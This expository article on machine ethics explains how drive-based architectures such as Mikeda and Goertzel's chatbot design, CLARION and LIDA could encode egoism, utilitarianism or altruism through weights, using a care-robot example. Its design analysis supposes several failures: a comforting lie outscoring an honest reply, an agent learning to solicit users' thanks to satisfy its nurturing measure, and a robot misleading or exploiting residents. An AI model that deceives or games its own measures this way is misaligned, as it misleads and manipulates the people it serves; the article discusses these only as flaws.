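# Machine ethics by weighted drives: how moral norms can be built into an artificial agent's motivations, and where such designs fail

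## Drives, weights and three moral norms

In machine ethics, computer scientists and philosophers try to build machines that act ethically without a person directing each act. Some artificial agents choose what to do by weighing internal needs, much as an animal weighs hunger against fear. One proposal is for designers to build a moral norm into such an agent by adjusting how much weight it gives each need, and above all how much it gives other people's needs relative to its own.

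In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 systems, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) give two main reasons for work of this kind. People need to be able to rely on machines that act on their own, and trying to program an ethical theory improves people's understanding of it. Some researchers hold that a machine should not act on its own where people disagree about the right act. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a choice with moral consequences. For example, if a care robot stays on its charger, someone who needs help may be left waiting.

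The survey also describes four kinds of ethical agent that the philosopher James Moor distinguished. An assembly-line robot that replaces a worker only has an ethical impact. An autopilot is implicitly ethical, because its designers made it safe without writing any ethics into it. An explicit ethical agent has normative premises in its program or its reasoning, where an inspector can find them. A full ethical agent makes judgements and can justify them, and so far only humans qualify. An agent whose code contains a number for the importance of other people's welfare seems to count as an explicit agent, but only barely, because an inspector can read the premise but the agent need not reason about it.

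Earlier programs in machine ethics also used weights. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes JEREMY, which applied a pleasure-based form of utilitarianism, and W.D., which the same developers built in response to critics of that theory. W.D. follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that several duties bear on a moral decision and that no single principle can settle it. Programs in this family score each possible action by multiplying the degree to which it satisfies each duty by that duty's weight and adding the results. They then select the action with the highest total as the right one. A drive-based agent applies weights to needs instead of duties, and the result makes the agent act rather than only giving a verdict.

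### Needs, deficits and drives

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner tracks two quantities, its battery charge and the cleanliness of the floor, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Both are needs, meaning that the machine's job is to keep them near a target, called the set point. The set point might be 80 for the battery, since a constant full charge wears it out sooner, and 90 for the floor. A set point can also be a band of acceptable values. The deficit is the distance between the current value and the set point. With the battery at 40 and the floor at 60, the deficits are 40 and 30.

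A deficit does nothing until some mechanism turns it into pressure to act. That internal pressure is the drive, and its strength at a given moment is the urge. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, a design for chatbots with explicit needs, compute it for each need as

urge = base weight × φ(set point − current value)

The base weight is a fixed number that represents how important the designer considers the need. The function φ converts a gap into pressure. Mikeda and Goertzel favour a curved function, so that pressure is weak for small gaps and rises sharply for large ones, but the vacuum cleaner example can simply use the gap itself. If both base weights are 1, the urge to recharge is 40 and the urge to clean is 30, so a machine that follows its strongest urge heads for the dock. If the designer raises the floor's base weight to 2, the urge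 to clean becomes 60, and the machine in the same state keeps cleaning.

Needs of this sort should be regulated rather than maximised. Mikeda and Goertzel want their agent to keep needs such as competence, affiliation and nurturing within bounds, and they warn against a system that would pursue nurturing without limit "like some pathological caretaker". *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) stresses that the set points for such bounds are not arbitrary in an agent with a vulnerable body, because its ability to function depends on them. The same is true, to a small degree, of a battery's charge. But no comparable physical fact determines how much affiliation a chatbot should have, so a designer has to decide.

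Drives can also guide learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to accumulate reward, a number it receives after an action. Ordinarily a designer stipulates what earns reward. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from needs instead. They combine all the deficits into one overall drive and define reward as the fall in that drive. In the simplest version, the overall drive is a straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared deficits. For the vacuum cleaner, that gives √(40² + 30²) = 50. Charging the battery up to its set point leaves only the floor's deficit of 30, so the drive falls to 30 and the reward is 20. If both needs are already at their set points, charging the battery from 80 to 90 raises the drive from 0 to 10, and the reward is −10. The reward for charging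 therefore depends on the machine's current state.

Yoshida and colleagues also present a proof that ties the two ideas together. As long as the agent discounts the future, counting later amounts somewhat less than earlier ones, the path that collects the most reward on the way to the set point is also the path with the least accumulated deviation. (Their vocabulary differs slightly: they call the deviation itself the need, where it is clearer to keep "need" for the quantity and "deficit" for the gap.)

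Machines of this kind date back to at least the late 1940s, when the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a set of four linked electrical units that responded to a disturbance by changing their own connections until every unit settled back within its limits. Around the same time, the American psychologist Clark Hull developed the drive theory that Yoshida and colleagues take as their starting point, in which drive links a bodily need to the behaviour that meets it. In a 1967 paper on motivation and emotion, Herbert Simon considered a mind that has many needs but can do only one thing at a time. He argued that it must be able to stop once it has met a goal well enough, and that urgent needs must be able to interrupt it, a function he assigned to emotion. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner later proposed Psi-theory, which models the whole mind as a system that regulates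 bodily, social and cognitive drives. In this theory, another agent's plea for help aggravates the social drive, so one individual's trouble puts pressure on another. The chatbot design of Mikeda and Goertzel descends from Psi-theory. Recent work on vehicles and robots uses the same loop. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), for example, gives navigating agents a motivational signal modelled on deficits such as low energy and time pressure.

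### Egoism, utilitarianism and altruism

This machinery is neither moral nor immoral without a norm, which is a claim about what an agent should do. In *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines*, the philosopher C. D. Broad compared three norms. The middle position, which he called neutralism, is that nobody has a special duty to himself as such or to others as such. Each person should do whatever most increases the balance of good over bad experiences among all conscious beings, whether that means giving something up for someone else or taking something that leaves someone else worse off. Broad thought utilitarians are committed to this view. It gives the sense of utilitarianism that matters for weights, which is that an agent should do what yields the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally, including itself.

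Egoism and altruism depart from that position in opposite directions. Broad allowed for mild versions of each, but the extreme ones are easier to state. Egoism is the norm that an agent should do what is best for itself. Altruism is the norm that an agent should do what is best for others and give its own welfare no weight. Under either norm, the neglected party can still matter as a means. An egoist looks after other people so far as they affect its own welfare, and an altruist robot would keep its battery charged so that it could help others.

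The norms require different acts when a small gain for one party means a large loss for another. Suppose that one act would benefit A and do B considerable harm, while an alternative would benefit A slightly less and do B hardly any harm. Egoism requires A to choose the first act. Altruism can require A to ruin himself to give B slightly more than B would have had anyway. Broad concluded that anyone who thinks the right act always has the best consequences has to reject both egoism and altruism. The norms also differ in how far agents' goals are compatible, which would matter to anyone building more than one machine. Under utilitarianism all agents share a single ultimate goal. Under egoism each agent has its own goal and the goals exclude one another, so two egoist robots in one care home would have reason to compete for the charger. Under altruism the goals differ but overlap widely.

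An egoist may still help others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines ethical egoism as the view that I morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises my self-interest, and then considers the argument that self-interest requires cooperation. People who break promises whenever it benefits them soon find that nobody accepts their promises. The argument is sound, but it covers only those who can cooperate or retaliate. It gives an egoist no reason to save a drowning stranger who can do neither. A frail resident of a care home may be in much the same position, so an egoist robot would help the resident only as long as doing so benefited the robot.

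The three norms leave out many moral views. Broad thought that common sense accepts none of them, since most people believe they owe more to their parents, children and benefactors than to strangers. Other theories do not rank acts by welfare alone. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts utilitarian designs, which balance one thing against another, with duty-based designs, which forbid certain actions whatever their consequences. Egoism, utilitarianism and altruism are natural candidates for weights because they have the same form. Kraut (1998), in *Egoism and altruism*, notes that Henry Sidgwick treated egoism as parallel to utilitarianism: the utilitarian should maximise the good of all beings, and the egoist should ultimately aim only at his own. Altruism has this form too, with everyone except the agent as the beneficiary.

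Each norm is easy to confuse with a psychological claim that resembles it. Psychological egoism is the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, his or her own welfare. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* treats it as an empirical claim about the motives people have, not the motives they should have. Evidence about people's motives can therefore count against it, but could not refute ethical egoism, the corresponding norm. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the psychologist Daniel Batson gave people who felt strong empathy for a sufferer an easy way to escape the unpleasant experience. They helped no less, which counts against the theory that they were only trying to relieve their own discomfort.

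Altruism as a psychological claim is much weaker than altruism as a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* counts an act as altruistic if the agent does it at least partly for another's sake. A driver who slows down near children because she cares about them and also fears punishment acts altruistically in this sense, even if she loses nothing by it. But she is not following a norm that gives her own welfare no weight. Similarly, an agent can be called altruistic in disposition if it gives other people's welfare any positive weight.

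The psychological counterpart of utilitarianism would be the claim that people are motivated by total welfare and give their own welfare no more weight than anyone else's. The classic utilitarians did not rely on this claim. Bentham opens *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* by asserting that pain and pleasure determine both what we will do and what we ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, John Stuart Mill was both a utilitarian and an egoist about motives, and he advocated social measures to get self-interested people to conform to utilitarian standards.

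A moral theorist has to take human motives more or less as they come, but the designer of a machine has some choice about its motives. A drive-based agent is not necessarily an egoist just because it acts to reduce its own drives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the same argument about humans with the example of two soldiers. One throws himself on a grenade to save others, and the other pushes someone onto it to save himself. If acting on one's own strongest desire is enough to make an act selfish, both soldiers are equally selfish, and the word no longer distinguishes them. It is more useful to ask whose welfare a robot's drives track, although philosophers also dispute whether such drives could ever amount to moral motives.

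### One machine, different weights

Changing the weights makes the same machine follow a different norm. The most important is the social weight, λ, which measures how much a change in another individual's welfare counts for the agent when an equal change in its own welfare counts as 1.

Mikeda and Goertzel describe two agents on one architecture. CompanionAgent guides people through meditation and reflection, while ResearchAgent searches literature and runs scientific tools. ResearchAgent puts more weight than CompanionAgent on competence and reducing uncertainty, and less on nurturing. In their worked examples, CompanionAgent responds to a distressed student with empathy and then a breathing exercise, while ResearchAgent responds to a vague request for a literature summary with a clarifying question. These examples give limited support to the idea that weights shape character, because the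 two agents also have different goals and available actions, and their designers present the architecture as a synthesis rather than a complete working system. Neither agent is meant to follow one of the three norms.

The proposal raises three separate questions. The first is whether weights can produce the behaviour that a norm requires, in awkward cases as well as convenient ones. The second is whether they will keep producing it as the agent's needs rise and fall, as it learns, and as people adjust its settings. The third, which even years of perfect behaviour could not settle, is whether the behaviour would be moral or only look like that of a moral agent.

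A small example illustrates all three norms. A care robot with a low battery works in a home where two people, Ann and Ben, want its help at the same time. It can recharge, help Ann while Ben waits, or help both. Helping both does Ann less good than helping only her, and it badly drains the robot's battery. The table shows how each option changes the welfare of each of them.

| Option | Robot | Ann | Ben |
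|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Help Ann | −1 | 7 | 0 |
| Help both | −6 | 5 | 5 |

The figures are invented, and comparing them assumes that a gain of 5 for Ben is as large as a gain of 5 for Ann, and that both are on the same scale as the robot's 4. Philosophers disagree about what such a scale would measure. Some identify welfare with satisfied desires, some with things that are valuable whether or not anyone desires them, such as knowledge, and some with a mixture. It is doubtful that a robot has welfare in any of these senses, so its column is best read as a stipulation about how far its needs move towards or away from their set points. The table also treats every outcome as certain, whereas a real robot would have to estimate what its help was worth to Ann and to Ben, probably from rather poor evidence.

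## How a motivational system turns needs into actions

To choose between recharging, helping Ann and helping both, the care robot needs a procedure that turns the state of its needs into an action. Weights enter it at particular steps, and the surrounding steps affect how much difference a weight makes. Mikeda and Goertzel divide the procedure into ten stages and write most of them as formulas. Their chatbots would repeat all ten stages at every turn of a conversation.

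Mikeda and Goertzel's design adapts two older systems, MicroPsi and OpenPsi. In Joscha Bach's MicroPsi, which follows Dörner's Psi-theory, features of the situation raise or lower modulators, which are settings such as arousal that change how an agent thinks and chooses without changing what it wants. OpenPsi, which Goertzel helped to develop, adjusts the modulators according to how novel or risky a situation is, how much effort it requires, and how much it helps the agent's goals. Systems of this kind have mostly been used for agents with bodies. Mikeda and Goertzel keep the mechanism but replace bodily needs with needs that arise in conversation.

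### From needs to urges

In the first stage, the agent takes in the user's latest message, the recent conversation and its memory of the user, then estimates its needs. Mikeda and Goertzel name seven: competence, the reduction of uncertainty, affiliation, affinity, legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence. Affiliation concerns whether the relationship with the user is intact, and affinity concerns its quality from moment to moment. Legitimacy concerns whether the agent is staying within ethical and safety limits, and nurturing whether the person needs care and the agent is providing it. At least legitimacy and nurturing therefore have moral content before anyone sets the weights.

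With subscripts for each need, the urge formula is

u_i(t) = ω_i · φ_i(t_i − n_i(t))

Here u_i(t) is the urge for need i at time t, n_i(t) is the need's current level, t_i is its set point and ω_i is its base weight. (Mikeda and Goertzel call n_i a deficit, but the subtraction only makes sense if n_i is the current level.) Each need can have its own function φ_i as well as its own weight.

They suggest a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, for φ. Suppose needs run from 0 to 100 and φ(gap) = 1 / (1 + e^((50 − gap)/10)). A gap of 30 gives 0.12 and a gap of 60 gives 0.73, so doubling the gap makes the urge about six times as strong. A curve this steep can easily outweigh differences in the base weights. If nurturing has a gap of 30 and competence a gap of 60, nurturing's base weight must be more than six times competence's for the urge to nurture to be stronger.

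A sigmoid also pushes in only one direction. When nurturing is above its set point, the gap is negative and the urge is close to zero, but nothing pushes the agent to nurture less. To keep a need within a range, as Mikeda and Goertzel intend, a designer would have to add a second term that grows with the excess.

### Modulators, feelings and appraisal

In the third stage, the needs and urges together set six modulators rather than selecting an action directly. Arousal is the sum of all the urges and governs processing speed and readiness to act. Resolution level governs how much detail the agent considers, and it is high when the urges are strong but nothing is urgent. Focus determines how firmly the agent sticks to its current goal and how confident it must be before it asserts something. Dominance sets the tendency to approach or avoid. Exteroception sets the balance between attention to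 the user and to internal matters, and valence gives the agent's processing a positive or negative tone.

The agent sets these modulators before it interprets what the user's message means for it, so it can interpret the same message differently in different states. When the distressed student opens a session with CompanionAgent, the pressure from nurturing, affinity and competence rises sharply, legitimacy stays normal, and arousal and exteroception are high. The fourth stage gives this combination of needs and modulators a readable label, "concern", which Mikeda and Goertzel call a feeling. The agent then appraises the situation by attaching tags such as user distress, working out which needs are most relevant, and identifying the source of the trouble.

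Next, the agent lists types of act it could perform, such as empathising, guiding the student's breathing, setting a boundary or staying silent. It finds the words only after it has chosen one. The weights can only rank the acts on this list, so if none of them would help the student, no weight on nurturing, however large, will make the agent help. Mikeda and Goertzel concede that they specify what this stage should produce more fully than how it should produce it.

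### Scoring, choosing and learning

The agent scores each candidate action a with the formula

Score(a) = Σ_i w_i · (∏_j C_ij(a))^(1/p_i) · ∏_k (1 − D_ik(a))

Here i runs over the agent's goals, which largely correspond to its needs, and w_i is the weight of each goal. The C terms are considerations in favour of the action, each between 0 and 1, and p_i is their number, so the middle part is their geometric mean. The D terms are discouragements, also between 0 and 1. If a reply scores 0.9 for warmth and 0.1 for relevance under the goal of nurturing, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.3, because a high score makes up less for a low one. A discouragement of 0.8 then multiplies the result by 0.2, giving 0.06.

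Mikeda and Goertzel intend the discouragements to make strong objections, especially about legitimacy or safety, work almost like a veto. But in their formula, a discouragement reduces only the term for its own goal. Suppose a comforting lie scores 0.9 for nurturing, while a discouragement of 1 reduces its legitimacy score to zero. An honest reply scores 0.4 for each goal. With equal weights, the lie still scores higher overall, 0.9 to 0.8. To make the objection decisive, the designer would have to enter it under every goal or remove the lie from the list of possible actions.

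The goal weights w_i are also distinct from the base weights ω_i in the urge formula, and Mikeda and Goertzel give no equation linking them. Raising only the base weight of nurturing would change the agent's arousal and quick reactions, but not necessarily its considered scores.

Those scores belong to a slow path. There is also a fast path, which responds to the most pressing need with little deliberation, because a user in crisis cannot wait for a long calculation. The agent blends the two:

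preference for a = b × (fast preference for a) + (1 − b) × (slow preference for a)

The blending number b lies between 0 and 1. It rises with urgency and arousal, and it falls when the situation is ambiguous, uncertain or risky from the point of view of legitimacy. Suppose that the fast path rates empathising alone at 0.8 and empathising followed by a breathing exercise at 0.2, while the slow path rates them at 0.1 and 0.9. If b is 0.3, the combined preferences are 0.31 and 0.69, and the agent goes on to the breathing exercise. If b is 0.8, they are 0.66 and 0.34, and it only empathises. (The figures are invented, but in Mikeda and Goertzel's example the two paths disagree in this way, urgency is moderate, and the agent chooses the longer response.)

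After acting, the agent compares the change in its needs with the change it expected. It labels the outcome by whether the act succeeded, who or what was responsible, and which needs it affected. Mikeda and Goertzel call this label an emotion, to distinguish it from the feeling that came before the act. If the student calms down, the agent's needs for nurturing, affinity and competence are better satisfied, and it becomes more likely to respond the same way in similar situations. What it learns therefore depends on how it measures its needs. For example, if its nurturing level went up whenever a user thanked it, it would learn to get users to thank it.

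In the last stage, the agent moves only part of the way to its newly calculated state. If arousal is at 30, the new value is 80 and the step size is 0.2, arousal moves to 40. This stage comes from MetaMo, a broader framework with a stability condition that should prevent small disturbances from growing into large changes in behaviour.

Mikeda and Goertzel report no tests of this proposal, such as a trial with users, a comparison with an ordinary chatbot or a run in which changing a weight changed an action. They work through the student's session and the vague request for a literature summary by hand, and describe the two agents' weights only as higher or lower. They also list the representation of values and legitimacy among the parts they have not adequately formalised, which is a serious gap for anyone hoping to build in a moral norm.

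### The strongest drive or the sum of all drives

CLARION, a model of human cognition developed by Ron Sun, calculates the strength of a drive differently. Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, a tutorial on the model, give the general form as

drive strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The gain acts as a base weight. The stimulus measures how relevant the current situation is to the drive, for instance whether company is available. In the tutorial's example, affiliation has a gain of 0.50 and a baseline of 0.20. With a deficit of 0.8, its strength is 0.20 when the stimulus is 0 and 0.60 when the stimulus is 1. Hunger has a slightly different formula, 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit), so a deficit produces some hunger even when no food is nearby. With the same deficit of 0.8, hunger's strength is 0.23 when there is no food and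 0.76 when the stimulus is at its maximum.

A robot with a helping drive modelled on affiliation would respond mainly to people it could perceive. If Ann is calling from the next room and Ben has fallen where the robot can't see or hear him, Ben's need adds nothing to the drive, however great it is. If the drive used the formula for hunger instead, the robot would still have some pressure to go and check. Mikeda and Goertzel's urge has no stimulus term, so opportunity matters only later, when the agent lists and scores its actions.

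CLARION has two levels of primary drives. The low-level drives are mostly physiological and include food, water, sleep, reproduction and the avoidance of danger. The high-level drives are mostly social and include affiliation, dominance, recognition, autonomy, honour, nurturance, curiosity and fairness. Wilson and colleagues treat these as more or less innate too. An agent can also acquire derived drives through conditioning or from instructions. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people differ partly because they weight the same drives differently, which is close to the idea that a designer can give a machine a character by choosing weights.

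Several drives are usually active at once, but the agent pursues one goal at a time, so it needs a rule for choosing the goal. CLARION allows two rules. Under winner-take-all, the agent finds the strongest drive and adopts the goal that serves it best. Under balance of interests, which Wilson and colleagues prefer, the agent scores each goal by multiplying the strength of each drive by the goal's relevance to that drive, then adding the results. Relevance means how well the goal has served the drive in the past.

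The two rules can give different results. Suppose the care robot's drives have strengths of 0.6 for energy, 0.5 for nurturance and 0.4 for affiliation. The table gives invented figures for how relevant three goals are to each drive.

| Goal | Energy (0.6) | Nurturance (0.5) | Affiliation (0.4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Help Ann in her room | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.68 |
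| Help Ann beside the charger | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

Under winner-take-all, the robot recharges alone because energy is its strongest drive. Under balance of interests, it helps Ann beside the charger, although no single drive ranks that goal first. If Ann cannot come to the charger, going to her room has the higher total, 0.68 against 0.60 for recharging. CLARION also adds a bonus to the current goal to stop the agent from switching back and forth. If the robot were already charging, a bonus of 0.1 would raise that goal's total to 0.70, and the robot would stay at the charger.

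Winner-take-all works poorly for norms that compare amounts of welfare. A social drive has no effect on the choice until it is the strongest, so a nurturance drive of 0.59 does no more for Ann than one of 0.01, and once it is the strongest, the robot's own needs stop counting. Adding the drives up lets each one count in proportion to its strength, but the result then depends on how the designer divides the needs. Nurturance and affiliation both favour helping Ann here, and without affiliation her room would score only 0.40 and lose to recharging alone. A designer could therefore give other people more weight just by splitting one social drive into two. Wilson and colleagues think the drives on their list are largely uncorrelated, which would reduce the problem in a model of people, but the drives that a designer chooses for a robot may be correlated.

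Mikeda and Goertzel's design contains a version of both rules. The fast path responds to the most pressing need, and the slow path adds up scores across goals, so the agent moves towards winner-take-all as urgency rises.

### Feelings and moral deliberation in LIDA

*A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, by Wallach, Franklin and Allen, describes LIDA, an architecture in which feelings serve as drives. Franklin's group developed LIDA as a model of human cognition based on Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. In that theory, many specialised processes work in parallel and compete for attention, and the winner's content goes out to all the others. LIDA repeats a cycle of sensing, attending and acting, which is assumed to occur five to ten times a second in humans.

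A feeling in LIDA is an item in memory that is always positive or always negative, with a strength that varies from moment to moment. The distress of running out of breath and the relief of breathing again are separate items. Feelings help information win the competition for attention, make associated actions more or less likely, and influence how forcefully the agent carries out an action. Up to a point, stronger feelings also increase learning. So LIDA has no single number for the importance of other people's welfare. The agent's values are implicit in the connections between feelings and the people, objects and situations it has encountered, which makes them harder for a designer to set or an inspector to read.

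Most choices take a single cycle, but an unfamiliar moral problem can start a longer deliberation. Wallach and colleagues give the example of someone tempted to copy Photoshop from a work computer onto a home computer. One process, a proposer, brings the idea to attention, and a timer starts. Copying is associated with stealing, so the idea calls up the rule against stealing from memory. An objector brings the rule to attention, which stops and resets the timer. A supporter might then bring up the fact that most of the use would be for work, which starts the timer again. The agent acts on a proposal once the timer runs out without a further objection.

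To keep this from going on forever, each proposal and objection loses strength whenever it comes to attention, and the timer runs for slightly less time after each restart. A strong proposal can therefore outlast a weak objection, and a deadline can force a decision while objections remain. The rule against stealing is not absolute in this process. With enough repetition, however, the agent may form a more specific rule against copying unlicensed software and connect it with negative feelings. That rule can then automatically keep the proposal from arising.

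Wallach and colleagues call the LIDA model "morally neutral" and acknowledge that a LIDA agent might act on strongly reinforced impulses without considering what others need. They add that the model still lacks a theory of mind, the ability to represent other people's beliefs and intentions, which it would need to function adequately among people. Deliberation alone would not make such an agent altruistic. If nothing in its memory connected another person's suffering with a negative feeling, and it knew no rule about such suffering, nothing would trigger an objection.

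### What the human evidence covers

Wallach and colleagues do not fit LIDA to any data on human moral judgement. An earlier program, IDA, found new postings for US sailors, but only parts of LIDA were running when they wrote. Their account of moral deliberation is a proposed design. The neuroscience they cite concerns the timing of the cognitive cycle, and they call that evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

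CLARION has closer contact with data. Wilson and colleagues simulated an experiment from 2003 by Lambert and colleagues, in which people saw a black or a white face and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. Some participants responded in private and others anticipated a public setting. The simulation represents the public setting as a stronger stimulus for the honour drive, and individual anxiety as a larger deficit. The strength of that drive, x, determines how often the simulated person responds by deliberate rules and not by trained associations:

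probability of a controlled response = −0.38x² + 0.20x + 0.58

The curve rises slightly to about 0.61 when x is 0.26, then falls to about 0.53 when x is 0.7. The simulation nearly matched the control estimates for Lambert's participants, which were about 0.60 in the private condition and 0.53 in the public one. It also came close to their tendency to give the stereotyped answer when control fails, but that match is weaker evidence because Wilson and colleagues had trained the model's network on estimates of that bias.

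In the simulation, a stronger drive for honour leads to more stereotyped errors, because the pressure interferes with deliberate control. This suggests that increasing a drive's weight may not improve behaviour, although the task concerns stereotyping rather than choosing what one ought to do.

In 2013, Ron Sun reviewed models based on CLARION and argued that human motivation plays an important part in explaining moral judgement. His account addresses findings on how physical force, intention and a distracting mental task affect people's judgements in dilemmas where sacrificing one person would save others. *Pushing moral buttons* (Greene, 2009) describes experiments on force and intention. An agent uses personal force when their own muscles generate the force that hits the victim, as when they push someone. Greene found that personal force affects moral judgement separately from physical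 contact and closeness, and that its effect depends entirely on whether the harm is intended.

A drive that responds only to the number of lives saved cannot reproduce this pattern, because the number can be the same with and without a push. A model of human judgement needs something more, such as an aversion to using force against people. A good fit to these findings would support CLARION as a theory of how people judge, but it would not show that they judge correctly. A designer who wanted a utilitarian machine would have to leave the aversion out, except where force led to worse consequences.

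### Where a norm can enter

The most direct way to build a norm into such a system is to change a base weight. Changing a set point has a different effect. Suppose φ is the plain gap, and nurturing has a base weight of 1 and a set point of 80. At a level of 70, the urge is 10, and either doubling the base weight or raising the set point to 90 increases it to 20. At a level of 80, the doubled weight produces no urge, while the higher set point produces an urge of 10. At a level of 40, the doubled weight produces an urge of 80, and the higher set point only 50. A larger weight therefore suits a norm of responding strongly to serious need, while a higher set point suits a norm of continuing to help people who are already doing fairly well.

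Neither change helps if none of the agent's needs concerns other people. Reweighting a vacuum cleaner's needs for a charged battery and a clean floor will not make it respond to its owner's loneliness. The designer has to add a social need, as Mikeda and Goertzel do with nurturing and CLARION does with nurturance and fairness. The designer must also decide what the new need measures. A need that measures how much care the robot provides can reach its set point while the person gets worse. Measuring the person's condition instead prevents this, as long as the robot's estimate of that condition is accurate.

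Modulators influence moral choices less directly. Greater exteroception would make the robot more likely to notice that Ben is waiting, which it must do before it can weigh his welfare. In Mikeda and Goertzel's design, a risk to legitimacy also shifts control towards the slow path, so the agent deliberates more when it may be about to do something wrong. Neither setting determines which outcome the agent considers better, so closer attention to Ben would help an egoist robot exploit him as much as it would help an altruist robot look after him.

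A designer can also add a filter that removes some actions before the agent compares the rest. A high score elsewhere can outweigh a discouragement attached to one goal, but not a filter, so a filter is the natural way to express a prohibition. However, it depends on how the agent classifies its actions. A filter that blocks anything labelled as lying will not stop a misleading reply that the agent has labelled as reassurance.

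## Writing egoism, utilitarianism and altruism as weights

A single formula covers egoism and utilitarianism, and a small change to it covers altruism too. The agent scores each option by

score = change in own welfare + λ × (sum of the changes in others' welfare)

and takes the option with the highest score. The social weight λ is 0 for an egoist and 1 for a utilitarian. An altruist gives its own welfare no weight, which no finite λ can represent, so its score consists of the sum of the others' changes alone.

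In the formula, λ is a constant that multiplies a change in someone else's welfare, whereas the base weight of nurturing in Mikeda and Goertzel's design multiplies a shortfall in one of the agent's own needs.

The formula goes back to the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth. Henry Sidgwick had divided the pursuit of happiness into an egoistic method and a universal one. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) objected that there could be any number of methods in between, in which the happiness of others "counts for a fraction" of one's own. He wrote in a footnote that if person X's utility is P and person Y's is Π, then X, in a calm moment, aims to maximise P + λΠ, where λ is a coefficient of effective sympathy.

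Edgeworth argued that without competition, two self-interested parties could settle on any of a range of contracts, and that sympathy narrows this range. Suppose two people are dividing ten hours of a helper's time, and each person's welfare is the square root of the hours they receive. Someone with social weight λ wants the number of hours x that maximises √x + λ√(10 − x), which is x = 10/(1 + λ²). If λ is 0 for both, each wants all ten hours. If it is 0.5, each wants eight, so only six hours are in dispute. If it is 1, each wants five, and the range shrinks to the utilitarian point, in Edgeworth's terms.

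### The care robot's choice

Under the welfare changes assumed earlier for the care robot, recharging scores 4 and helping Ann scores −1 + 7λ. Helping both Ann and Ben, who then gain 5 each, scores −6 + 10λ.

| Option | Egoism (λ = 0) | Utilitarianism (λ = 1) | Altruism (own weight 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | **4** | 4 | 0 |
| Help Ann | −1 | **6** | 7 |
| Help both | −6 | 4 | **10** |

The egoist robot recharges, the utilitarian robot helps Ann, and the altruist robot helps both. To find where the choice changes, set two scores equal. Recharging ties with helping Ann when 4 = −1 + 7λ, which gives λ = 5/7, or about 0.71. Helping Ann ties with helping both when −1 + 7λ = −6 + 10λ, which gives λ = 5/3, or about 1.67. (Recharging also ties with helping both, at λ = 1, but at that point helping Ann beats them both.)

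Each threshold is the robot's loss divided by the others' gain. If the robot helps Ann instead of recharging, it loses 5 and others gain 7. If it helps both Ann and Ben instead of only Ann, it loses another 5 and others gain only 3 more. The utilitarian robot leaves Ben waiting because it counts everyone's welfare equally, and the extra loss is larger than the extra gain.

Any λ between 0.72 and 1.66 gives the utilitarian choice here, so a designer does not have to set λ exactly, and a tester who sees the robot help Ann learns little about the value of λ. To check that λ is close to 1, the tester needs cases in which the robot's loss and the others' gain are nearly equal. For example, a utilitarian robot should accept a loss of 10 so that others gain 11, but not a loss of 11 so that they gain 10.

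A high λ does not amount to altruism either. A robot with λ = 2 helps both residents, as an altruist would, but unlike an altruist, it would refuse to give up 3 so that they gained 1 more. To include altruism on the scale, the designer can give the agent two weights that add up to 1, one on itself and one on others. The weight on others is then λ/(1 + λ), which is 0 for egoism, 1/2 for utilitarianism and 1 for altruism, and the thresholds become 5/12 and 5/8.

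A robot that estimates other people's welfare poorly can also behave just like one with a low social weight. If a robot with λ = 1 estimates every benefit to Ann and Ben at half its true value, its scores are 4, 2.5 and −1, and it recharges. A robot that estimates the benefits correctly but has λ = 0.5 gets the same scores.

A utilitarian designer also may not want to build a robot with λ = 1. Edgeworth noted that a pure utilitarian might think it best to suppress his benevolence towards competitors. Similarly, a robot that protected its battery more than utilitarianism seems to require might do more good over a year, because it would break down less often. The designer would then judge the results by utilitarianism but give the robot a different λ.

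### Social value orientation

Psychologists measure something close to λ in people, which they call social value orientation. *The impact of inequality on social value orientation* describes it as the tendency to consider other people's welfare compared with one's own. In one common test, people choose between three ways of allocating points to themselves and someone else. In an item from *Wherefore art thou competitors*, the options are 480 points each, 540 for themselves and 280 for the other person, or 480 for themselves and 80 for the other person.

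The formula scores these options as 480 + 480λ, 540 + 280λ and 480 + 80λ. The equal split scores highest if λ is above 0.3, and the option with 540 scores highest if λ is between −0.3 and 0.3. Someone who prefers 480 and 80 has a λ below −0.3, which means they will accept 60 less for themselves to leave the other person worse off. The test classifies people as prosocial, individualistic or competitive if at least six of their nine choices fit one type. It gives only a coarse estimate of λ, since this item separates 0.2 from 0.4 but not 0.4 from 4.

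Murphy and colleagues devised a finer measure, in which people make six choices along sliding scales of payoffs. The result is an angle:

angle = arctan((mean payoff to other − 50) / (mean payoff to self − 50))

The test measures both payoffs from a reference point of 50. If people could choose any point on a circle around that point, someone who maximised own payoff + λ × other's payoff would choose the angle whose tangent is λ. Egoism would correspond to 0°, utilitarianism to 45° and altruism to 90°.

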